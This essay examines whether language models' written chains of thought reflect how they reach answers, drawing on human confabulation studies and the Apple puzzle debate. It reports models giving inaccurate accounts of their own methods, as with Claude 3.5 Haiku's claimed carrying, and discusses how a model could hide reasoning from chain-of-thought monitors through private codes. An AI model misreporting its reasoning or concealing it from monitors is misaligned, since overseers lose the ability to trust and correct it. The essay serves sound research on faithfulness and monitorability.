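Researchers can also alter the chain of thought instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without half its steps, those steps apparently weren't necessary. The steps mattered much more for some kinds of task than for others. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations become less faithful as models get larger. A larger model can do more of the work on an easy question in its hidden computation, so it may rely less on the text.

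Tests that delete or alter written steps can miss a step that contributed to the answer, or wrongly suggest that one did. Barez and colleagues illustrate the first problem with the square root of 144. A model may retrieve 12 from memorised facts, calculate it, and match the question to similar ones, all at once. If researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still produce 12 in one of the other ways, even if the deleted line contributed to the original answer. The second problem can arise when an altered chain is unlike anything the model would write. A different answer may then show only that the unfamiliar text disrupted the model's processing.

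Models sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and then don't use the mistaken result. Arcuschin and colleagues documented these *silent corrections* in 2025, and Barez and colleagues give an example. A model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter, 30. Using 16 would give 33. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation, and the steps don't show the correction. A reader can see that something is wrong, unlike when the steps leave out a hint the model used. But correcting the faulty line wouldn't change the answer, because the model didn't rely on it.

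Barez and colleagues also discuss Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. They class this as a failure of completeness, and describe explanations of this kind as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because the model claimed to have used a method that it hadn't used. It also gave this account after the answer, too late to affect the result, so the case is better evidence about explanations that models give on request than about the steps they write before answering. Haiku was also a small model from 2024.

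### How many steps matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each step in a chain of thought contributes to the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, had the model answer immediately afterwards, and compared its confidence in its original answer with and without the change. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, to see whether the step alone could lead to the answer. A step's score is the average size of the two differences in confidence.

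Suppose that with the earlier steps intact, the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.900 after the original step and 0.896 after the altered one. With the earlier steps also altered, the probabilities are 0.300 and 0.294. The differences are 0.004 and 0.006, so the score is their average, 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less.

They found many such steps in recent models. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers changed the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. Decorative steps are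 therefore not limited to old or tiny models. Larger models generally had fewer of them, contrary to the trend that Barez and colleagues take from Lanham's study.

But a low score doesn't always mean that a step had no effect on the answer. Because the model has to answer straight after the altered step, the score can be low for a step that matters only through its effect on later steps. Ann's divisions by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, for example, would score low. If somebody changed the remainders or crossed out all six lines, "17 × 23" would still establish the answer, even though those divisions led her to try 17.

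Zhao and colleagues partly answer this. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This alone shows only that the model could use the shorter text, not that it could have written it. But they also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened solutions. It then wrote an average of 488 tokens per MATH problem, down from 732, and still got 88% right. So at least some of the missing steps were unnecessary, even for finding the answer.

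Steps that affect the answer are mixed in the chain of thought with steps that don't, and the two look alike, so it is hard for a reader to know which line to correct. In experiments, adjusting a model's hidden state could make it follow or ignore a particular step while the words stayed the same.

### Dots and borrowed traces

Researchers have also removed the meaning from the intermediate text. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues at New York University found that models could solve some problems they otherwise failed if they produced a string of dots before answering. The dots contain no steps, so the benefit must come from the extra computation the model performs while producing them. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". But the dots helped only with certain kinds of problem, and the models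 generally needed special training to benefit from them.

Kambhampati and colleagues trained small transformers on mazes, the routes through them, and records of the search that found those routes. The search method, A*, finds the shortest route by keeping lists of the squares it has explored and those it could explore next. Each line of a record is either a valid move in the search or not, so a program could check everything the models wrote. Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record followed by a correct route, or a valid record followed by a wrong route.

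The researchers then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with a search through a different maze. These models found routes about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a model may benefit mainly from a consistent pattern in its training text, whatever the text means. Similarly, they report that larger, pretrained Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect intermediate steps than after training on correct ones.

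Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls *approximate retrieval*. The intermediate text makes the model more likely to produce a suitable answer, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. On this view, the text affects the model's answer, but the meaning a reader sees in it may be accidental. He gives the example of the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1's chains of thought. A person usually says "aha" after something has changed in their mind, but when a model writes "aha", the only change is one more word in its input.

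He adds that training a model to write more readable text can make its answers less accurate. An earlier version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text. After DeepSeek retrained it to write more legibly, its accuracy fell, with no measured improvement in whether the steps were valid.

The maze experiments show that a model can learn to benefit from text whose apparent meaning is irrelevant, but not that ordinary models have learned to do this. Someone could teach a child to count with the names of flowers, but this wouldn't show that other children's number words are meaningless. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn to use words roughly as people do, but we have to test that model to find out whether it does so in its chains of thought.

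### When the model can't do without the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that on hard enough problems the text must carry part of the reasoning. Their argument depends on how a transformer is built. For each token, the hidden computation passes through a stack of layers in order. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only through the text, since each new token enters at the first layer.

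Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model with 100 layers can do one step per layer. The model can do only 100 steps before it has to write something down and start again from the first layer, so it must pass its results through the text at least nine times. If those results were wrong, the rest of the calculation would go wrong too.

This is also why the experiment with dots is less damaging than it first appears. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. A problem that the model can solve with dots therefore didn't need a long chain, and we can't infer from the experiment what happens with problems that do.

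Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. A model could use ordinary words as a private code, like the program that writes 52 for 42. They think current models mostly don't, because they learned to write from human language, but warn that training which rewards only final answers might change this. A model could also write down the long calculation but keep a short, decisive consideration, such as what the user wants to hear, in its hidden computation.

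It also matters how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish such tasks from those for which a model merely tends to write its reasoning out, and their argument covers only the first kind. Many hint tests use multiple-choice questions that a model could answer without writing anything, so they test the second kind. MATH is no longer difficult for leading models either, which may be one reason Zhao and colleagues found so many decorative steps there. But they saw a similar pattern when a small reasoning model attempted problems from the harder AIME competition, where only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. And if newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without a detailed written record, as OpenAI's researchers have found, fewer tasks now need one.

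### Text, hidden states or extra computation

These experiments seem to point in different directions partly because writing a chain of thought changes several things at once. It puts steps on the page, changes the model's hidden states, and gives the model more computation before it answers. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, turns these into three hypotheses about where a model's reasoning mainly takes place:

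- It takes place in the text, so the meaning of the written steps is what leads to the answer.
- It takes place in the hidden states, and the text is only a partial report of them.
- Neither matters much in itself, and models do better simply because they get to compute for longer.

The silent corrections support the hypothesis about hidden states, the dots support the one about extra computation, and Korbak's argument supports the one about the text, at least for long calculations. But few of the experiments compare all three. Each hypothesis can explain why a model would do better when it writes a chain of thought first than when it answers at once.

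Wang proposes an experiment with six versions of the same task. One is an unaltered baseline. In another, the researchers change the meaning of a relevant written step, and in its control version they alter a similar amount of text without changing anything relevant. They also change the hidden state that carries an intermediate result, with a control in which they make a comparable but untargeted change. In the last version they only give the model more computation. The hypotheses predict different results:

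| What the researchers do | If reasoning is mainly in the text | If it is mainly in the hidden states | If only extra computation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a relevant written step | The answer changes more than in the control | Little difference from the control | Little difference from the control |
| Change a relevant hidden state | Little difference from the control | The answer changes more than in the control | Little difference from the control |
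| Add computation without relevant steps | Little improvement | Little improvement | Most of the usual improvement |

The researchers should also record when the model settles on its answer. If they can read the answer from the hidden states well before the model writes the relevant steps, those steps probably describe a decision it has already made.

Wang ran experiments along these lines on three models and found that the result depended on the task. On school arithmetic, methods that worked on hidden states beat the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points with equal resources. Damaging the text while preserving the relevant hidden state also did less harm than the reverse. On questions that required combining information from several documents, methods that worked on the text did best, by 2.3 points. Extra computation did best on competition mathematics, by 3.4 points, and no approach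 was clearly best on programming. Wang concludes that researchers should by default study mainly hidden states, but does not conclude that reasoning always takes place there.

The differences are small, and the set-up helps explain at least one. In the task with several documents, a written plan controlled what the model could retrieve, so the text was bound to matter. The hypotheses also overlap, since a written step can affect the answer only by changing the hidden states of the model that reads it. Even if the results clearly favored the text, they wouldn't establish that people can follow it. If a model wrote in a private code, changing a relevant step would still change the answer, but a reader who took the words in their ordinary sense would look for the error in the wrong place.

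No outsider can run the full experiment on the leading models, because it requires their raw chains of thought and access to their hidden states. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest products. The Apple researchers tested whether models could solve certain puzzles, and a model can get better at puzzles without its written steps becoming more faithful, so Bubeck's reply to them doesn't settle whether the written steps produced the answer. The companies can test faithfulness on their own models, as Anthropic did in the hint experiments.

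## What experiments show about people's accounts of their own reasoning

Psychologists were influencing people's judgements and checking whether their explanations mentioned the influence decades before anyone tested language models by adding hints to their questions. People often give a different reason and believe it. A sincere but false explanation of one's own judgement or action is called a *confabulation*.

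### Causes that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

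In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, some said it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

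After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the people mentioned the moving cord. Even they may have been guessing. Maier first showed some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had already found did not help. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord had played no part.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did tasks that the pairs were expected to influence. For example, memorising "ocean" and "moon" was expected to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight tasks of this kind, memorising the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked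 the box.

But a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pairs account for only about half of the 20% who gave it. Nisbett and Wilson could show that the group's explanations left something out, but they couldn't tell whose explanation was wrong. They acknowledge that another cause may often have mattered more than the one they were studying, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

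### Do people know more than an observer would?

Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly lead to it, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, their explanations will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like the position of the pair of stockings they chose. An observer who knows only the circumstances should be able to explain the judgement just as accurately.

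Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant's intelligence and three other qualities, then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other women, who hadn't seen the file, predicted how much each fact would influence each rating.

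For the intelligence ratings, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). The observers' predictions were at least as accurate, at 0.98. For the likability ratings, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and for the other two ratings it was close to zero. The observers were about as accurate as the readers on these three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of special access to one's own mind unless it is more accurate than an observer's.

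That standard is sensible, but this was a weak test of it. Each correlation compares only five averages, one per fact, so we can't tell from it whether individual readers knew what had influenced them. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and found evidence that they did, to some extent.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

An experimenter who wants to show that a particular person's explanation is false needs a case in which the reason given can't have been the cause. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described such a case in 1978. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy. After this operation, each half receives visual input from only one side of a display and mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left half can produce speech.

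The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half of the patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that was speaking hadn't seen the snow. This is hard to explain except as confabulation. But there have been few such patients, and their brains were unusual even before surgery, so we can't infer from this case how often healthy people do the same.

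Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, created a similar situation with healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three cases he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. The figure was still no higher than 26% after counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something.

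The rest gave reasons for choosing a face they had in fact rejected, and some mentioned details that only this face had, such as earrings. According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, these explanations didn't differ in emotion, detail or confidence from those for real choices. Johansson told the Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had missed the swap and weren't afraid to mention it.

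Researchers call this *choice blindness* and have since found it with tastes, smells and voices. McLaughlin and Somerville found it with investments in *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013). In a 2012 survey about moral principles, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers. More than half of the participants often missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments against the opinion they had just expressed.

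When someone explains a choice she never made, her explanation can't be a true account of how she made it. People's explanations of their real choices may still be true, but a listener can't tell the two kinds apart by how detailed or confident they sound.

### Rejecting one's own argument

Choosing between faces or stockings takes only a quick preference, and few people would call it reasoning. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used the same trick with short logic problems in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* to see how carefully people check arguments they have written.

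In a problem of this kind, the reader might learn that a shop sells apples and that none of its apples are organic, and then have to decide what follows about the fruit in the shop. The reader has to supply the premise that apples are fruit. It follows that some of the fruit isn't organic, but readers may be tempted to answer that none of it is, or that nothing follows. In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online chose from five answers to each of five problems and wrote an explanation each time.

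The researchers then went through the problems again. Each time, they reminded the participant of her answer, showed her a different answer with an explanation that they said came from somebody else, and let her change her mind. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other explanation. For the remaining problem, they swapped the answers, telling the participant that she had given an answer she hadn't and presenting her real answer and explanation as another person's.

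When the researchers described the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Only about a third of these could say which problem it had affected, so some probably hadn't noticed at the time. The researchers still excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed. Of the remaining 108 participants, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they wrongly believed was theirs.

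That figure alone doesn't show that they checked the argument. Somebody who always keeps the answer with her name on it, and never reads anyone else's reasons, would also reject her own argument in this experiment. But such a person would reject her good and bad arguments equally often. The participants rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones, and a second experiment produced almost the same results:

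| People who missed the swap | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected their own argument for a right answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Had the right answer before judging the argument | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer afterwards | 62% | 64% |

In the second experiment, 174 new participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer, and could change the answer if the argument didn't convince them. Among those who later missed the swap, 24% of people whose first answer to the crucial problem was right abandoned it, compared with 20% of those whose first answer was wrong. Writing an argument therefore didn't help them tell good answers from bad. The later improvement also didn't come just from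 seeing the problem twice, because this second look hadn't improved their answers.

Most of these people did roughly what Cora did with 391. They had an answer, wrote a justification for it, and were satisfied with the justification whether or not it was sound. Yet a few minutes later, many of them saw what was wrong with the same argument when they thought a stranger had written it, so they were able to check it but hadn't done so when they knew it was theirs.

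Trouche and colleagues suspect that how carefully people examine an argument depends on whether they agree with its conclusion, not on who wrote it. Earlier studies had found that people also examine other people's arguments superficially when they like the conclusions. Consistent with this, Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which the source, whether highly trusted or highly distrusted, didn't seem to affect how people evaluated equally strong arguments. If Trouche and colleagues are right, a second reader is most useful when she doubts the answer. A colleague who is sure that 391 isn't prime may overlook Dan's false digit sum as easily as Dan did.

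Mercier and Sperber's theory of why people reason like this is that reasoning works best in discussion, where it is often sensible to open with a weak argument. If the argument persuades the other person, the speaker saves some effort, and if it doesn't, she can use the objections to improve it. The experiment is consistent with this theory but doesn't test it against others.

Participants who took their own arguments for a stranger's still accepted about a third of the bad ones and rejected more than two fifths of the good ones, so the study doesn't show that people are good at checking strangers' arguments either. Discover magazine pointed out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be those who had done well on the problems. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 30% of those with a wrong one. The results therefore describe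 roughly the less successful half of the participants, some of whom may not have been paying much attention to a ten-minute task that paid 70 cents.

### Asking the right question

In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that psychologists had often exaggerated unconscious influences because their tests of awareness were poor. To test awareness well, researchers have to ask people about the information they actually used, before they forget it. Newell and Shanks doubted that the researchers in the stockings study had done this. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and favoured a later pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before, they would usually choose a pair on the right. But they could truthfully deny having chosen by position, because they had chosen by comparing the pairs.

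*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that researchers confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may accurately report that she chose the last pair of stockings because it felt softest, without knowing why it felt softest. This fairly defends her honesty and perhaps her introspection. But the stockings were identical, so her explanation would mislead anyone who used it to predict her choice if the pairs were reordered.

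Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with better methods in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices. Only 40% of participants weighed all the features in the systematic way that earlier studies had assumed everyone used. Others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single feature.

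In the two versions of the experiment that used homes, the average correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. About half of the participants in the homes studies had relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82.

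The participants also did better than observers, a comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed as a test. The observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned more for more accurate answers, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though participants might instead have drawn on other knowledge about themselves.

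People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing, so most people got at least part of their method wrong. The conditions also made accurate reports easier. The choices were alike, the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the features appeared in a table, unlike a stranger's accent or the order of some stockings.

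The instruction to pay attention may have mattered. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) suggests that people miss some of their own mental processes for the same reason that viewers busy with another task miss a gorilla walking through a scene, and that they could notice these processes if they looked. The evidence so far is indirect, and much of it comes from therapy and meditation. If Morris is right, some of the failures in the older experiments came from inattention rather than a permanent limit on what people can know.

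### Thinking aloud

Nisbett and Wilson did not claim to have shown that people can never report their thinking accurately. Their participants answered questions seconds or minutes after making a judgement. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that answering questions afterwards is very different from *thinking aloud*, in which people say whatever they are thinking while they work on a task.

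Suppose Ben thinks aloud as he divides 391 by 7. He might say, "350, that leaves 41, take off 35, leaves 6, no." He needs each number for the next step, so it is already in his mind and he only has to say it. If we ask him the next day why he tried 7, he has to remember or reconstruct his reason, and may give one that merely sounds right. Ericsson and Simon also warned against asking people to explain themselves during a task, because working out an explanation can change how they do it.

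In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, to test whether speaking during a task changes how well people do it. Each study compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did, with an average correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

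Asking someone to explain her thinking can improve it, but her explanation is then a poorer guide to how she would have thought without being asked. Thinking aloud avoids this problem. The meta-analysis measured people's performance, not the accuracy of their reports, so it can't show that what they say is true or complete. The best reason to believe Ben is that he couldn't easily have reached 6 without the numbers he spoke, and a listener can check that each one leads to the next.

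Even a good report made during a task will leave out causes that never came to mind. If Maier's participants had thought aloud, they would probably have said so when they thought of a pendulum, but they still wouldn't have mentioned the moving cord.

The experiments show that people often don't know what caused their quick preferences and judgements but readily give reasons for them anyway. A person's report deserves more trust when she gives it while working through a problem in steps and has to keep each step in mind to reach the next. An accountant who adds up a client's expenses aloud is probably describing the addition accurately. If someone later asks why she trusted the client, she may say that his receipts were in order and sincerely believe it, although she would have questioned the same receipts from a man she liked less.

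## What human error and confabulation imply for machines

An accountant who can't say why she trusted a client can still reason, and her firm will probably let her go on doing its books. Defenders of language models often ask for the same treatment for models. Their *parity argument* goes like this:

1. People make mistakes when they reason, and they confabulate.
2. We still say that people reason, and we often trust them.
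3. Language models' faults are of the same kind.
4. So those faults don't show that models fail to reason, or that models deserve less trust than people.

Line 4 contains two conclusions, and the one about reasoning needs much less support than the other. Dan was reasoning even though he added up the digits of 391 wrongly, so a wrong sum can't by itself show that a model isn't reasoning. This only removes an objection. It doesn't show that the model is reasoning, because tossing a coin to decide whether a number is prime also gives wrong answers, and no reasoning is involved.

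People and language models could have exactly the same faults and still not deserve the same trust. Two pharmacists may both misread labels, one once in ten thousand prescriptions and the other once in fifty. Trust depends on how often someone makes mistakes, whether anybody would notice, and what happens afterwards.

### The puzzles that models failed

The parity argument got a public test in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported how reasoning models did on four kinds of puzzle. The paper came from the Apple researchers whose results Bubeck dismissed. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may not place a disk on a smaller one.

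A simple way to move a stack of *n* disks is to move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31, and eight take 255.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. All the models became less accurate as the number of disks grew, and beyond a certain number their accuracy was close to zero. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 50. The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well short of their length limit. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help.

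A small, steady rate of slips can produce a "collapse" like this one. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 31 moves without an error in about 73% of attempts and 255 moves in about 8%. A bored person would show a similar collapse. But a steady rate of slips wouldn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

*The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), from the newsletter Interconnects, replies that humans fail in similar ways. Students also give up early in a very hard exam, and the writer admits to having filled exam pages with a routine he happened to know in order to trick the grader into giving partial credit. He concludes that individual failures can't prove that an ability is absent. He is right, though a pattern of failures can still be evidence. His exam example helps the case for models less than he suggests,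 because a student who bluffs isn't solving the problem. It shows that people who can reason sometimes don't, and a critic could say the same about a model's chain of thought.

### Lacking an ability or failing to use it

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, which is an ability, from *performance*, which is what somebody does on a particular occasion. Someone who can divide by 17 may still get it wrong with a fever. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model may likewise fail a test despite having the relevant ability, because something else interfered, or pass without that ability, because its training text contained the answers.

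To find out which, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) suggested that the obstacle was the length of the answer. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. According to Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Lawsen's comment was a joke, was largely written by Claude Opus, and contained mathematical errors.

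Its arguments still have to be judged on their merits. Lawsen himself calculates that the models had room to write out solutions for about 12 disks, but most failed before nine. He replies that they chose to stop early, and quotes output in which one model said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early can't explain a wrong move at about move 50.

RCR Wireless (2025) objected that the program proves little, because a model that has seen the code before may be recalling it. This seems fair for such a famous puzzle. But Ann learned trial division at school, and we don't conclude from this that she failed to reason. More importantly, knowing a method and carrying it out are separate abilities. The models could apparently write down the method, but they failed to carry it out even when the researchers supplied it.

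Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi only because the full answer is so long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole problem.

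Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed Lawsen's best criticism, which concerned the River Crossing puzzle. In it, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and the rules forbid certain groups from being together. Shojaee and colleagues had included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted failures on these against the models. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

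Later work showed that a model's reliability depends heavily on the system around it. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They told it the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had repeated runs vote on each move. The resulting 1,048,575 moves contained no mistakes. The model was able to make each move, but it couldn't reliably make hundreds in a row on its own. People use checklists because they have the same difficulty with long sequences of steps.

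### OpenAI's reply, and what critics wanted to show

Bubeck blames the failures on how companies trained models that are now obsolete. He told Quanta Magazine that models "starting with GPT-5.5" don't have the problem. He didn't cite a new run of the experiment, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

He may well be right about the puzzles, given how much models have improved since. Kambhampati accepts that newer models can follow a procedure for longer, though unevenly, but he thinks they mostly do so by absorbing more examples rather than learning the procedure. Solving a puzzle with ten disks instead of seven wouldn't settle this. A better test would be a new puzzle with an equally simple method, since nobody could have trained a model on its solutions.

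Even if new models succeeded completely, that would not settle whether the old ones reasoned. On the parity argument, whatever the new models do, the old ones can be compared to a person who can solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks but not eight. That person has still worked out how to solve it with seven.

Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, has said that the models' process isn't logical, since they couldn't follow a method they had been given. He said the study wasn't meant to show that having limits makes models unintelligent. But the experiment had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would make 255 correct moves with the same instructions and no disks to look at.

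In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that many people fail with eight disks, but replies that this is why people invented computers, and that nobody wants a machine that fails to carry the one just because people sometimes do. He adds that people often fail because they run out of memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory shouldn't fail for that reason. This is a good reply to the conclusion about trust, but it doesn't refute the conclusion about reasoning, because a tool can reason and still be a bad choice for moving disks.

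### Are the mistakes of the same kind?

Some of the reasoning errors that language models make closely resemble human ones. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds valid, but the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, across several kinds of logical task. The models were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

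Other mistakes look unlike human ones. Millière and Buckner report that models that solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. People get the ordinary version wrong because they answer too fast, whereas a model that has read it thousands of times may still answer that the two weigh the same when someone has changed the weights.

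One reply to this comes from an older form of the parity argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* compared an earlier GPT model with a five-year-old who answered the same questions. It suggested that people don't have a perfect model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, mistakes unlike ours may show that a language model has different habits of thought, without showing that none of them count as reasoning. But such mistakes make it harder to know when to rely on its answers.

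### The charge of a double standard

The argument about confabulation is older in philosophy. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who object to opaque algorithms may be applying a double standard. If a judge refuses bail because she thinks the defendant will run away, we accept that explanation and don't ask what happened in her brain, which wouldn't help the defendant's lawyer anyway. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. Zerilli and colleagues use his term and hold that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should take a similar form, and that some proposed rules would demand more from machines than people can provide.

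Language models now give explanations of this form when asked. The experiments with hints showed that these explanations can leave out what decided the model's answer. People's explanations can do the same, as the shoppers with the stockings showed, so Zerilli and colleagues could say that people and models should still be held to the same standard.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which people should demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human, and apply their arguments to automated transport. An example from Barez and colleagues shows why this demand makes sense for cars. A self-driving car's vision system might detect a cyclist but classify her as a road sign, while the car's written explanation is that there were no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the explanation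 would look for a fault in detection and leave the classification fault in place.

A human driver who hits a cyclist may also give a wrong account of what she saw. A more detailed account of her visual system would be of little use, because nobody can open her up and repair it. Barez and colleagues add that we have no right to inspect people's thoughts at will, whereas we may inspect a model's hidden computation. It is therefore reasonable to require a fuller account of a model's reasoning than of a person's. But current methods for inspecting models are expensive and often coarse, so requiring a full internal account of every answer would rule out most uses of language models, including safe ones.

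A double standard is unfair only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. So the dispute depends on line 3 of the parity argument and on several proposed differences between human reasons and a model's.

### Being bound by a reason

Suppose a manager turns down an applicant because she dislikes his accent, but says it was because he has no driving licence. If she hires somebody without a licence next week, her colleagues will want to know why, so she may well require one from then on. Her false explanation would then be a fairly good guide to her later decisions.

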